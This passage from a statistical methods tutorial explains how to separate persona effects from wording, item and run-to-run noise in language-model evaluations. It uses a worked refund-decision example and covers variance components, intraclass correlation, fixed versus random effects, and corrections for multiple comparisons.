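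Giving each attribute its own multiplier still improved the scores by 1.5 to 5 points over a single multiplier, and the improvement was significant in four of the six models. So rewording also changes the attributes' relative strength. The change in overall strength mattered more in Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, but in the other four models the separate multipliers improved the score by more than the single multiplier had. Other changes to the prompt did less harm. Gains often remained useful when the researchers changed only the worked examples in the prompt or the persona's country of residence.

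The correlation between two wordings can be high even when the differences between attributes change. If two attributes have gains of 1.1 and 0.9 under one wording and 0.9 and 1.1 under another, the correlation measured around zero is 0.98, although the difference between them has reversed. In the study, such correlations between wordings were 0.97 to 0.99. Subtracting the average gain lowered them to between 0.15 and 0.63.

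Adding background to a persona can almost eliminate a trait's effect. When Zhou and colleagues put a single trait into a full profile of a fictional person, the base models showed only 2 to 10% of the effect that the trait had alone. The company should not assume that a lawyer persona described in one line will decide like one with a page of biography.

### Artefact, or real but specific?

Suppose the lawyer persona raises refunds on one model but not on another. The first result may be due to chance or to one particular phrase, or the effect may be real on the first model and absent on the second. The second model's results cannot distinguish between these explanations, because both predict no effect there.

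Testing the first model on new items can show whether chance explains a difference between models. Zhou and colleagues estimated gains separately from two halves of their questions. From the agreement between the halves, they calculated reliabilities of 0.80 to 0.92 for the full estimates. But the median correlation between different models' gains, after removing the average, was 0.24. In the 29 transfers with significant losses, simulations attributed a median of 8%, and at most 17%, of the gap between borrowed gains and a model's own to estimation noise, so the differences between models are mostly real.

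An effect that is reliable across questions could still come from the wording of one phrase, since every question may include that phrase. Comparing the three descriptions of the lawyer can rule this out. If all three raise refunds on the first model and none does on the second, the effect is probably real and specific to the first model.

By this reasoning, the age gap in medical advice that Weeber and colleagues found is probably real but specific to one kind of cue, an explicit statement of age. The gap was above 10 points whether the age appeared in the system prompt or the user's message, averaged over five phrasings of each. We can infer little from it about users who don't state their age. The best persona in one of Guerra-Solano and Li's settings is more likely to be an artefact, because picking the highest of 41 scores favours personas that scored well by chance.

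An effect may generalize even if a second test doesn't show it. The second cue may not have conveyed the persona, as with Jeanbaptiste. Asking the model in a separate run what it infers about the person can help detect this. The second test may also be too imprecise. Suppose the lawyer persona raises refunds by 6 percentage points on one model and 3 on another, each with a standard error of 2. The first result is significant (p = 0.003) and the second is not (p = 0.13), but the difference between them could easily be due to chance (p = 0.29). Researchers should compare the two estimates directly instead of counting how many are significant.

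How widely an effect must hold depends on the claim. If a company's assistant sees customers' names but never their stated ethnicity, an audit of that assistant should use names, and a gap between names would still matter even if stating ethnicity explicitly produced no effect. A claim that language models in general give older people different advice needs to be tested with several cues and several unrelated models. Tülu 3 and Llama 3.1 should not count as two, because they share a base model. Testing a model released after the analysis was fixed also guards against selective analysis.

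For the refund decision, the analyst could repeat the plain prompt, the three lawyer descriptions and their three neutral partners on a model from another developer, then return to the first model and ask for a score instead of a label. Changing the model and the format separately is better because if both change at once and the effect disappears, either change could be the reason.

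## How is variation divided among persona, wording, item and chance?

Suppose the analyst now asks the model to score each customer's case for a refund from 1 (very weak) to 5 (very strong) instead of labeling it. The lawyer persona's scores average 0.20 points higher than its neutral partner's. Whether that gap is meaningful depends on how much the averages would vary for other reasons, several of which affect the same data.

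Variance decomposition measures how much each of these reasons contributes to the variation. A variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root is the standard deviation. Variances are convenient here because, unlike standard deviations, they add up when the sources are independent.

### One score, six terms

Let the analyst write several descriptions of each persona and run each description several times on every complaint. Each score is then an overall average μ plus six deviations:

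$$Y_{piwr} = \mu + \alpha_i + \pi_p + \omega_{w(p)} + (\pi\alpha)_{pi} + (\omega\alpha)_{w(p)i} + \varepsilon_{piwr}$$

Here *p* is the persona, *i* the item, *w*(*p*) one of that persona's wordings and *r* the run.

| Term | Symbol | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Item | α | A television that arrived smashed scores higher than a sofa in a colour the customer regrets |
| Persona | π | The lawyer scores all complaints higher |
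| Wording within persona | ω | "Act as an attorney for customers" gives higher scores throughout than another description of the lawyer |
| Persona-by-item | πα | Under every description, the lawyer is generous about faulty goods and strict about missed deadlines |
| Wording-by-item | ωα | The word "retailers" in one description raises scores only for complaints about shops |
| Repeat noise | ε | The same prompt returns 3, then 4 |

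Both π and πα are persona effects, since both recur across descriptions, but πα can cancel out in the average. It can also be larger than π. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) includes data from people who answered the same survey questions twice. Of the variance that remained after removing differences between the questions, 6% came from people's general tendency to answer high or low, and 55% came from stable differences specific to a person and a question.

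Wording is "within persona" because the lawyer's third description has no counterpart among the neutral persona's descriptions. The analyst can, however, give both personas the same reworded task instruction, so any effect it has equally on both cancels out of the gap.

### How a crossed design separates the terms

The design is crossed, meaning that every description is paired with every complaint, so the analyst can make comparisons in which only some terms change. Two runs of one prompt on one complaint differ only in repeat noise. Two descriptions of the lawyer, applied to one complaint, also differ in ω and ωα. Averaging this difference over many complaints shrinks ωα and the noise, leaving mostly ω.

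Mean squares turn these comparisons into estimates. A mean square measures the spread associated with one term, on a scale where all the mean squares would be equal on average if repeat noise were the only variation. With *I* items, *W* wordings per persona and *R* runs, the expected values are

$$\begin{aligned}
E[MS_{\varepsilon}] &= \sigma^2_{\varepsilon}\\
E[MS_{\omega\alpha}] &= \sigma^2_{\varepsilon} + R\sigma^2_{\omega\alpha}\\
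E[MS_{\pi\alpha}] &= \sigma^2_{\varepsilon} + R\sigma^2_{\omega\alpha} + WR\sigma^2_{\pi\alpha}\\
E[MS_{\omega}] &= \sigma^2_{\varepsilon} + R\sigma^2_{\omega\alpha} + IR\sigma^2_{\omega}
\end{aligned}$$

Suppose 100 complaints, five wordings and four runs give mean squares of 0.20, 0.60, 2.40 and 16.60, in that order. Repeat noise is 0.20. The other variance components follow by subtraction:

- wording-by-item: (0.60 − 0.20)/4 = 0.10
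- persona-by-item: (2.40 − 0.60)/20 = 0.09
- wording: (16.60 − 0.60)/400 = 0.04

When a true component is close to zero, the subtraction can give a negative estimate. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), which applies this method to automated essay scoring, follows the usual practice of setting these to zero.

Many researchers fit a mixed-effects model instead. The software finds the variances that make the observed pattern of scores most probable, usually by restricted maximum likelihood. In the statistical language R, the model for this example is `score ~ persona + (1 | item) + (1 | persona:wording) + (1 | persona:item) + (1 | persona:wording:item)`. With a complete, balanced design and no negative estimates, it gives the same variance estimates as the mean squares. It can also handle missing scores, but it does not correct for a persona that refuses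 to score the hardest complaints.

A design can separate only the terms that it repeats. Without reruns, wording-by-item variation and chance variation between runs merge into one residual. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability* collected 14,400 scores but only one for each combination of conditions, so it could not separate the two. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns that studies taking a single output per prompt may attribute chance variation to the prompt.

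Leaving a term out of the statistical model has a similar result. *Measure what Matters* (2025) gave language models situational judgment tests and found that persona accounted for 3.75% of the variance and the residual for 57%. The statistical model had no persona-by-scenario term, so the paper treats 3.75% as a lower bound and warns against interpreting the residual as pure noise.

Using only one description per persona is the most serious gap for our purposes, because the persona and its wording then always change together and no analysis can separate their effects.

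### Twenty runs of one wording, or four runs of five?

The analyst can afford 2,000 calls per persona, which is 20 for each of the 100 complaints. The variance of a persona's average score is

$$V = \frac{\sigma^2_{\omega}}{W} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\pi\alpha}}{I} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\omega\alpha}}{WI} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\varepsilon}}{WIR}$$

Each component shrinks as the design takes more separate draws from it. Both personas judge the same complaints, so the item term α cancels from the gap between them and is left out. The standard error of that gap is √(2*V*).

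| Source | Variance | 1 wording, 20 runs | 5 wordings, 4 runs | 20 wordings, 1 run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | 0.04 | 0.0400 | 0.0080 | 0.0020 |
| Persona-by-item | 0.09 | 0.0009 | 0.0009 | 0.0009 |
| Wording-by-item | 0.10 | 0.0010 | 0.0002 | 0.00005 |
| Repeat noise | 0.20 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Total *V* | | 0.0420 | 0.0092 | 0.00305 |
| Standard error of the gap | | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.08 |

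With one wording per persona, the standard error is 0.29, so a gap of 0.20 could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.49). An analyst who leaves out the wording row gets a standard error of 0.06 and a p-value of about 0.002. An analyst who counts only repeat noise gets a standard error of 0.014, which makes the gap look 14 standard errors wide. Neither could detect the mistake from the data, because this design provides no information about wording variance.

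Repeat noise is the largest source of variance in a single score, but it contributes almost nothing to the variance of the average. Infinitely many runs of one wording would remove only 0.0001 from a total variance of 0.0420 and leave the standard error at 0.29. Even a million complaints would leave it at 0.28. Spreading the same 2,000 calls over five wordings would cut the standard error to 0.14, and spreading them over 20 would cut it to 0.08, small enough for a gap of 0.20 to be significant.

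With three descriptions per persona, the minimum recommended earlier, the standard error here would be 0.17, small enough to detect a gap of about 0.35 but not one of 0.20. These variances are invented, though. If the wording variance were 0.002 instead of 0.04, a single wording would give a standard error of 0.09. A small pilot with several wordings can show which wording variance is closer to the real one.

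### What counts as one observation?

The example quantifies Lin's warning against treating repeated completions as independent participants. By the figures above, 2,000 calls with one wording give about as much information about the gap as 10 calls per persona that each use a new wording and a new complaint.

Real evaluations have the same problem. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, used comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two model answers. Three model judges scored each comparison under five prompts. With 100 comparisons, the share of 95% confidence intervals from one judge and one prompt that contained the average over all judges and prompts was reasonably close to 95%. With 2,000 comparisons, it was only 78%, because the extra data narrowed the intervals around the result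 for that one judge and prompt.

Messing also reanalysed a leaderboard of coding agents whose published intervals reflect only variation between reruns of the same 89 tasks. Those intervals separated four of the 16 pairs of models ranked next to each other. When the intervals also included variation from the choice of tasks and from the software around the model, they separated none of the pairs.

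### Are personas and wordings fixed or random?

The standard error of 0.06 is right if the company will deploy one exact lawyer prompt and wants to know whether it produces higher complaint scores than one exact neutral prompt, because wording variance is irrelevant to that comparison. If the analyst instead writes that "the lawyer persona" raises scores, 0.06 is the wrong figure, because that claim covers descriptions nobody has tested.

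Statisticians express this as a choice between fixed and random effects. A factor is fixed if the conclusion concerns only the levels in the study, and random if those levels are a sample from a larger set that the conclusion should cover. In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark criticized researchers for treating a sample of words as if it were the whole language, which he called the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) applies Clark's argument to claims about what GPT-4 can do. It adds that no simple method can establish which details of an experiment are safe to ignore, so researchers have to use judgment.

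Wordings should nearly always be random, since few people care about one particular phrase. Personas are fixed when a study compares specific ones, such as a lawyer and a neutral assistant, and the result is the gap between them. They are random when a study estimates how much personas matter in general. The result is then the variance across personas, and the sample has to represent some population of them, which a few hand-picked characters rarely do. Messing treats items and prompts as random but judge models and temperatures as fixed, reasoning that researchers usually choose a judge deliberately and do not want to generalise to all models.

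Omitting a random factor from an analysis can produce many false findings. Oberpriller, de Souza Leite and Pichler (2022), in *Fixed or random?*, simulated the height of plants on two to eight mountains. Temperature had no effect on average, but its effect varied from mountain to mountain. An analysis that ignored the mountains reported a significant temperature effect about 20% of the time when this variation was small and 80% when it was larger, instead of the expected 5%. In a persona study, items or wordings correspond to the mountains.

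A single model that includes both items and wordings is better than running one test across items and another across wordings. Psycholinguists have often used a similar pair of tests for participants and stimuli, and *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* points out that this does not keep the false-positive rate at its intended level.

### From variance components to the intraclass correlation

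The intraclass correlation, the share of variance that lies between personas, follows from two mean squares. With *k* runs per persona,

$$ICC = \frac{MS_{\text{between}} - MS_{\text{within}}}{MS_{\text{between}} + (k-1)MS_{\text{within}}}$$

The expected value of *MS*_within is the variance between runs, and the expected value of *MS*_between is that variance plus *k* times the variance between personas. The numerator therefore estimates *k* times the between-persona variance and the denominator estimates *k* times the total variance, so *k* cancels.

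If each persona has only one description, the variance "between personas" includes everything specific to that description. Suppose the analyst tests many personas and finds a persona variance of 0.04, with the other components as before. The intraclass correlation for a single complaint is then (0.04 + 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.10)/0.47, or 0.57. Only the persona and persona-by-item effects would carry over to a new description of the same persona, and they account for 0.13/0.47, or 0.28, of the variance.

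The difference is even greater for average scores over 100 complaints. The personas' identity accounts for 49% of the variance in those averages, and nearly all the rest comes from how the analyst happened to word the persona descriptions. Yet the intraclass correlation with one run of each complaint is 0.98, which could be mistaken for near-perfect measurement of the personas.

*The Chameleon's Limit* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports intraclass correlations for 1,144 personas, each a list of 26 attributes such as age, occupation and political views. Each of eight models wrote three self-introductions per persona at a temperature of 0.9. Seven features of the texts were measured, including length, vocabulary and the rate of hedges such as "maybe". The average intraclass correlation ranged from 0.17 for MiniMax-M2-Her, a role-play model, to 0.51 for Qwen3-4B. So about 83% of the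 variation in MiniMax-M2-Her's texts was between texts written as the same persona. Averaging three texts per persona would raise these correlations to about 0.37 and 0.75.

The intraclass correlation depends on the feature. For Qwen3-4B, it was 0.68 for first-person pronouns and 0.41 for hedging. These are features of prose, so we can infer little about verdicts from these figures. For GPT-5-mini's survey answers, the run-to-run shares that Suchecki and Florès reported imply an average intraclass correlation of about 0.83.

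Intraclass correlation also rises when a model varies less between runs, so a high value isn't necessarily a sign of vivid personas. Qwen3-4B had the highest average correlation and the most repetitive openings, with only 57% of its first sentences unique. Xiao and colleagues also used a single template for all personas, so their results do not show whether the differences would persist if the same attributes appeared in a paragraph of ordinary prose.

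They did examine verdicts in another way, by asking the models to judge the 131 Reddit disputes that Liu and colleagues had used. Political ideology explained at most 0.5% of the variance in any model's ratings. Some of that is chance, since randomly assigning 1,144 personas to four groups would explain about 0.3% of the variance on average.

### How shares depend on what the researcher varied

Messing decomposed the variance in the average score of a safety benchmark in which three model judges assessed 141 responses from four chatbots as safe or unsafe. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance, differences between items of the same category for 20.8%, and disagreement between judges about particular items for 16.7%. The wording of the judges' instructions accounted for less than 0.5%.

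Wording still had an influence, because the interaction between wording and judge accounted for another 12.4%. Rewording moved different judges by different amounts, which largely cancelled out across the panel but would not for someone using only one judge. Repeat noise also came to less than 0.5% because the shares describe an average over many calls, although it was large for single items.

As in the refund example, the components can predict the precision of other designs. Using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% but require nine times as many judgments. Using five prompts, three judges and eight repeats would require 120 times as many judgments as the one-judge, one-prompt design and reduce the standard error by only another 5%.

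On the MMLU knowledge test, all the prompt terms together accounted for 2.7% of the variance when four prompts were compared. Messing excluded a fifth prompt, which left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses to it ran out of space before giving an answer. Including that prompt and scoring those responses as wrong would have raised the share to 70%. Excluding it was reasonable because it changed the answer format as well as the wording, but the result depends heavily on what counts as a rewording.

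Neither of these analyses involved personas. *The Unsampled Truth* (Schwager, Hau and colleagues, 2026) gave personality questionnaires to 13 small open-weight models under five personas. It used five versions each of the persona's description, the task instruction, the questionnaire item and the answer symbols, such as 1–5 or A–E. Every combination of these, across the five personas, made 3,125 prompts per item. The study read the answer probabilities directly, so there was no sampling noise.

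They measured the difference between two prompts, *d*, by how far probability has to move along the answer scale to turn one set of answers into the other. If *N* is the number of prompts, the share of variation that component *k* explains is

$$R^2_k = 1 - \frac{SS_W(k)}{SS_T}, \qquad SS_T = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i<j} d_{ij}^2$$

*SS*_W(*k*) is the sum of the results of applying the same formula separately to each group of prompts that share a version of *k*. If answers to prompts with the same persona are much closer together than answers to prompts with different personas, the persona explains a large share of the variation.

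On the main questionnaire, answers to two prompts meant to be equivalent differed on average by 0.50 to 1.05 points on a five-point scale, depending on the model. For most models and most items, the four incidental components together explained more variation than the persona did. The persona's share grew with model size, but the incidental components still explained more on some items in 14-billion-parameter models.

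That comparison is between four incidental components combined and the persona alone. If all five explained the same amount, the incidental ones would hold 80% of the explained variation, so a share above 50% doesn't mean that any single one explains more than the persona. In most models, the instruction and the answer symbols had the largest effects on the answers. Researchers can keep both the same for every persona, which removes their shared effect from any gap between personas. This does not remove interactions, which Schwager and colleagues left out of their analysis.

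The wording of the persona description, which has to differ between personas, was among the components that affected answers least. This is encouraging for persona studies, although some of this modest effect may come from changes in meaning. In one persona's original description, she sometimes puts off reviewing her finances, while in another version she has "financial struggles". A model could reasonably infer from the second version that she worries more.

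The persona's share depends just as much on which personas the researcher chose. Schwager and colleagues took theirs from a general collection and suggest that they may say too little about personality to anchor the answers. In *Stable Personas* (2026), by contrast, the personas differed in how strongly they showed the symptoms that the questionnaire measured, and the persona explained about 90% of the variance. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026), language models rewrote consumer complaints in the voices of different people. Persona effects common to both sets of rewrites made up 1.6% of the variance within a complaint, while the choice of rewriting model made up 47%. Adding a noisier source of variation to a study lowers the persona's share without changing its effect, so variances on the original scale are easier to compare across studies than percentages.

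### How 3.1% can fail a test of negligibility

In *CoMPASS*, Singh, Keavney and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots encourage users to become emotionally attached to them. Claude Sonnet 4 played four users, including a 22-year-old computer science student and a 58-year-old widower, in 800 conversations with eight models. A judge scored the chatbots' replies from 0 to 3 for how strongly they encouraged attachment.

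The researchers expected the user's persona to make almost no difference. Before collecting data, they recorded that they would call its effect negligible only if the standard deviation between personas was less than 0.15 times the residual standard deviation. For the overall score, the persona accounted for 3.1% of the random-effect variance, differences between conversations for 18.0% and the residual for 78.9%. The ratio of standard deviations was √(3.08/78.94), or 0.198, which was too high for the effect to count as negligible. The ratios for three narrower scores were higher, at 0.237 to 0.258.

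Small effects look smaller as shares of variance, because variance is the standard deviation squared. A limit of 15% on the standard deviation is a limit of 2.25% on the variance, and the persona variance was 3.9% of the residual variance. The persona's share also depends on which sources of variance are counted. The 3.1% leaves out the variance due to the chatbot and the type of conversation, which made up 43% of the total. Including it would lower the persona's share to about 1.8% without changing the differences between personas. Singh and colleagues accept the result of their rule and describe the persona as a minor source of variance, without claiming that it makes no difference.

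The estimate is also imprecise because it rests on only four personas. If persona effects follow a normal distribution, a 95% confidence interval for a standard deviation estimated from four personas runs from 0.57 to 3.7 times the estimate, even when each persona's average is known exactly. For the ratio of 0.198, that interval is 0.11 to 0.74, so the data do not establish whether the ratio is above or below the limit of 0.15. With 30 personas, the interval would run from 0.80 to 1.34 times the estimate.

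Oberpriller and colleagues found that with few groups, variance estimates were biased, imprecise and often exactly zero. They advise using at least eight groups, but still recommend a mixed-effects model when there are fewer, switching to fixed effects if the software estimates a variance of zero. That advice is for researchers who want to estimate an average effect, such as that of temperature, rather than the variance between groups. Researchers who want to estimate the variance between personas can only improve their estimate by using more personas.

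### Yes/no verdicts

The model of added deviations suits a five-point score better than a yes/no verdict. A verdict that is "refund" with probability *p* has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*) across repeats, so a persona that raises *p* from 0.5 to 0.9 also reduces the noise variance from 0.25 to 0.09. Interactions can also depend on the scale. If the lawyer persona adds the same amount to the log-odds of a refund on every complaint, the probability moves more on borderline complaints than on easy ones, which produces a persona-by-item interaction in the probabilities but not in the log-odds.

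For this reason, researchers often fit a logistic mixed-effects model, which places the terms on the log-odds scale. The intraclass correlation then has two versions, which Nakagawa, Johnson and Schielzeth (2017), in *The coefficient of determination R2 and intra-class correlation coefficient*, distinguish. If σ² is the variance between personas in log-odds, then

$$ICC_{\text{latent}} = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \pi^2/3}, \qquad ICC_{\text{observed}} \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \frac{1}{p(1-p)}}$$

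where π is the ordinary constant 3.14. The latent version describes an unseen continuous score that the model is imagined to cut into "yes" and "no". The observed version approximates the correlation between the verdicts themselves. With σ² = 0.25, the latent figure is 0.07 whatever the refund rate. The observed figure is 0.06 if the model grants half of the refunds and 0.01 if it grants 95% of them.

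Some statistical packages report only the latent ICC. *Intra-cluster and inter-period correlation coefficients for cross-sectional cluster randomised controlled trials* warns against using it directly to plan a sample size. The usual correction multiplies the required number of answers by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ICC*, where *m* is the number of answers per persona. With 20 answers per persona and a 95% refund rate, this factor is 2.3 using the latent ICC and 1.2 using the observed ICC, so an analyst who used the latent ICC would plan for almost twice as many calls as necessary.

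Published shares of variation for yes/no outcomes can also change with the scale. When Messing refitted the MMLU analysis in log-odds, the share due to prompts rose from 2.7% to 6.1%.

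## How do tests of many personas produce false findings?

Suppose the analyst tests a long list of personas, instead of one lawyer, to see which ones change refunds. Luz de Araujo and Roth used a list of 162. If none of the 162 had any effect, and the analyst compared each with the plain prompt at the usual 5% threshold, about eight (162 × 0.05) would still appear significant. With seven models and five datasets, the analyst would make 5,670 comparisons and could expect about 284 false findings. If *m* tests are independent, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95ᵐ, which is 60% for 18 personas and 99.98% for 162.

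Comparing a published count of significant results with the number expected by chance helps readers interpret it. Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025), in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, gave four models knowledge questions under personas that differed in sex, ethnicity or migrant status. They ran 720 pairwise tests, so chance alone should have produced about 36 significant differences at the 5% threshold. They found five, and two after correction. The count is probably low because each test used 100 questions and counted only those on which one persona was right and the other wrong. With five such questions, the exact p-value is 0.06 even if the same persona is right on all five. The result is no evidence that these personas affect accuracy, but the tests could have missed small effects.

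When the same researchers asked for salary advice, 111 of 400 comparisons were significant, compared with about 20 expected by chance. Most of those differences are too large to be random variation between repeated runs. But each persona had only one description, so some of the differences may come from how that description was worded.

### Three corrections on one list

Suppose the analyst compares six personas with the plain prompt and gets the p-values below. An asterisk marks results that are significant under each correction.

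| Persona | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | 0.001 | 0.0083* | 0.0083* | 0.0083* |
| Shopkeeper | 0.009 | 0.0083 | 0.0100* | 0.0167* |
| Nurse | 0.027 | 0.0083 | 0.0125 | 0.0250* |
| Pensioner | 0.030 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 | 0.0333* |
| Student | 0.045 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 |
| Farmer | 0.300 | 0.0083 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

Without correction, five personas would be significant. Bonferroni's method divides the 0.05 significance threshold by the number of tests, here six, and only the lawyer remains significant. Each test then has at most a 0.05/6 chance of a false finding, so the chance of any false finding across the six is at most 0.05, however the tests are correlated.

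Holm's method starts with the smallest p-value, compares the *i*-th smallest with 0.05/(*m* − *i* + 1), and stops at the first one that exceeds its limit. Once the lawyer's p-value has passed, only the five remaining comparisons could produce a false finding, so the limit for the shopkeeper rises to 0.05/5.

The Benjamini–Hochberg method compares the *i*-th smallest p-value with a limit of 0.05 × *i*/*m*. It finds the largest p-value that is within its limit, here the pensioner's, and counts that result and every result with a smaller p-value as significant. The nurse's result is therefore significant even though its p-value, 0.027, is above its own limit.

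Bonferroni and Holm control the family-wise error rate, which is the probability of even one false finding across all the tests. Holm never yields fewer findings than Bonferroni, so Bonferroni's main advantage is simplicity. Benjamini–Hochberg controls the false discovery rate, the average share of false findings among those reported. This guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive correlation. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a first screening, when the analyst will retest every persona on the shortlist. If the company is going to act on a claim about one persona, Holm is safer.

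### Eighteen developers and one baseline

The three methods give the same result for the personas in *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026). The prompts told a model that it was assisting a developer of a given nationality, gender and level of experience, which made 18 personas. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote one solution to each of 1,055 programming problems for each persona, and one with a neutral prompt. It solved 67.6% of the problems with the neutral prompt. Eight personas had p-values below 0.05 before correction, but only one, a junior non-binary developer from India, remained significant under each of the three methods. Accuracy for that persona was 3.6 points lower than with the neutral prompt (p = 0.0007).

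All 18 personas scored below the neutral prompt. If the comparisons were independent and the prompts equally good, all 18 would score lower by chance in about one study in 262,000. But every comparison uses the same run of the neutral prompt, so if that run scored high by luck, every persona would look worse. If all 19 prompts were equally good, the neutral one would score highest in about one study in 19.

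Comparing every persona with the same baseline also makes false findings cluster in some studies. If 162 personas have no effect and their scores are otherwise independent and equally noisy, studies would still average eight false findings, but about 13% would have none and about 10% would have more than 20.

Correcting for multiple comparisons cannot fix a faulty baseline. On a second model, GPT-OSS-120B, all 18 personas scored higher than the neutral prompt, and all 18 differences remained significant after every correction. However, the model failed to complete 275 answers under the neutral prompt, compared with an average of 203 per persona. The reported accuracies are all fractions of 1,055, so the missing answers appear to have counted as failures. Among completed answers, accuracy was about 49.6% with the neutral prompt and 51.0% with the personas. This reduces the personas' average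 advantage from 4.5 points to 1.4, though the completed problems differ between conditions.

### Which tests belong to the family?

A family of tests is the set of comparisons over which a study controls its rate of false findings. In the programming study, each family was the 18 comparisons for one measure on one model. The study also measured how maintainable the code was and how well it followed style rules, so it made 108 comparisons across three measures and two models.

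Putting all 108 tests in one family would change the result for Gemini's accuracy. Bonferroni's limit would drop to 0.00046, and the one significant persona would no longer be significant. Holm would keep it, because 41 smaller p-values elsewhere in the family would pass first and raise its limit to 0.00075. Benjamini–Hochberg would add three more significant personas, because its limit rises with the number of small p-values in the family.

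Because the choice of family can change the result, researchers should define the family before they look at the p-values. A reasonable rule is to include every comparison that could have supported the same claim. Under this rule, the family contains 18 comparisons for the claim that some persona lowers Gemini's accuracy, and 108 for the claim that a developer's demographics affect generated code.

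Most persona studies use narrower families. *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models* (2026) corrects for three comparisons within gender or age and six within race. Weeber and colleagues treated each of 144 combinations of attribute, cue and task as a separate family, tested at the 1% level. Even if personas had no effect, one or two of those families would be expected to contain a false finding. Among 24 families, the chance of at least one false finding is about 21%. Coincidence could therefore easily explain the one significant combination for names in the system prompt, but not the 20 of 24 for "I am" statements.

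Readers can correct for a different family of tests if a study publishes its uncorrected p-values. *More Than Just Style* (2026) reports both corrected and uncorrected p-values and states the size of each family.

### Why the best and worst personas look extreme

A study that reports only the gap between its best and worst personas has also made many comparisons, because it picked the most extreme of all possible pairs. If all personas have the same true score and independent, normally distributed errors, the expected gap is about 5.4 standard deviations of that error for 162 personas and 4.1 for 30. On an 817-question test with 60% accuracy, one standard deviation is about 1.7 points, so chance alone would produce an expected gap of about 9 points among 162 personas and about 7 among 30.

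Those figures assume that each persona answers different questions, but personas usually answer the same ones, and a hard set lowers all their scores together. If the correlation between any two personas' results is *r*, the expected gap is multiplied by √(1 − *r*). Suppose that for any two personas, one is right and the other wrong on 8% of the questions. The correlation is then 0.83, and the expected gap for 162 personas drops from 9 points to less than 4. A 6-point gap would therefore look like chance only if the correlation were ignored.

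The best persona's score is also too high as an estimate of how it will do next time. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. The persona that comes first is usually both good and lucky, and the luck does not carry over. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the average size of the error:

$$\text{overstatement} = (1-h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured effects, *h*² is the share of their variance that is real, and κ*ₖ* is the expected maximum of *K* standard normal values, which is about 2.67 when *K* is 162. If σ is 2 points and half the variance is real, the best persona will appear 5.3 points better than average, but its true advantage is about 2.7 points.

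The same reasoning applies to the worst persona. In the programming study, Gemini's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.90 points across the 18 personas. If two personas disagree with each other about as often as each disagrees with the neutral prompt, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.73 points. Only about a third of the variance would then be real, and the best estimate of the junior Indian developer's drop would be roughly 2.2 points instead of the observed 3.6.

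### Choosing on some items and scoring on others

The usual remedy is to choose the persona on one set of items and score it on another. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) recommends three sets. Researchers draft prompts freely on 10–20% of the labelled items, compare a fixed list of candidates on 40–60%, and use the remaining 20–30% only to score the best candidate.

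Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, tested several strategies for selecting a persona, using 162 roles and 2,410 factual questions. One strategy was to use the role that had scored best on the training questions. On held-out questions, most strategies were only marginally better than picking a role at random, and with a Qwen model they were worse. The test set had only about 480 questions, so the study could have missed an advantage of a point or so.

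Zheng and colleagues found that accuracy rose significantly when they picked the best role for each test question in hindsight. They treat this accuracy as an upper bound, but it is a very loose one. If each of 162 roles had an independent 5% chance of answering a question correctly, at least one would be correct 99.98% of the time. Real roles give similar answers, so luck raises accuracy less than this, but it could still explain much of the apparent gain.

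Retesting the lawyer persona on held-out complaints can show whether its effect was a fluke of the original complaints, but the effect could still be a fluke of how the lawyer was described. A fair retest therefore needs both new complaints and a new description of the lawyer.

### Shuffling the labels

A permutation test estimates how extreme the results would be if the persona labels had no effect. For each complaint, the analyst randomly reassigns the verdicts among the personas, then recalculates the gap between the highest and lowest refund rates. If *r* of *B* shuffles give a gap at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (*r* + 1)/(*B* + 1). Each verdict stays with its complaint, so the shuffled data keep the correlation caused by shared items. The calculation also accounts for the number of personas. *PerfArena* (2026) uses this kind of test to check whether the spread among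 13 code-writing models is larger than chance would produce.

A permutation test can produce false findings if the analyst shuffles the wrong unit. Helm and Priebe (2026), in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, asked simulated shoppers whether they would buy a product that a customer had mentioned. They divided 50 ways of asking for sneakers into two halves and compared the halves as if they were different products. Because the product was the same, the tests should have reported a difference only 5% of the time, but in some configurations standard tests did so more than 80% of the time. Those tests treated each shopper as independent evidence, even though all the shoppers had seen the same sentences and an appealing sentence made many of them more likely to buy. Adding more shoppers made the problem worse.

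Helm and Priebe instead average the difference over all shoppers for each pair of wordings, then randomly reverse the signs of those averages. This kept the error rate at or below its intended level, but the test needs enough pairs. With five pairs there are 32 patterns of signs, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or about 0.06.

The refund analyst faces the same limit. To test whether an effect comes from the lawyer persona rather than a particular phrase, the analyst would shuffle whole descriptions between the lawyer and the neutral persona. With three descriptions of each, there are only 20 ways to divide them, so the p-value can't be lower than 0.10. With four of each, it could be as low as 0.03. If the analyst keeps each lawyer description matched with its neutral partner, the test needs six pairs to reach 0.03.

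### The persona that seemed to respond to incentives

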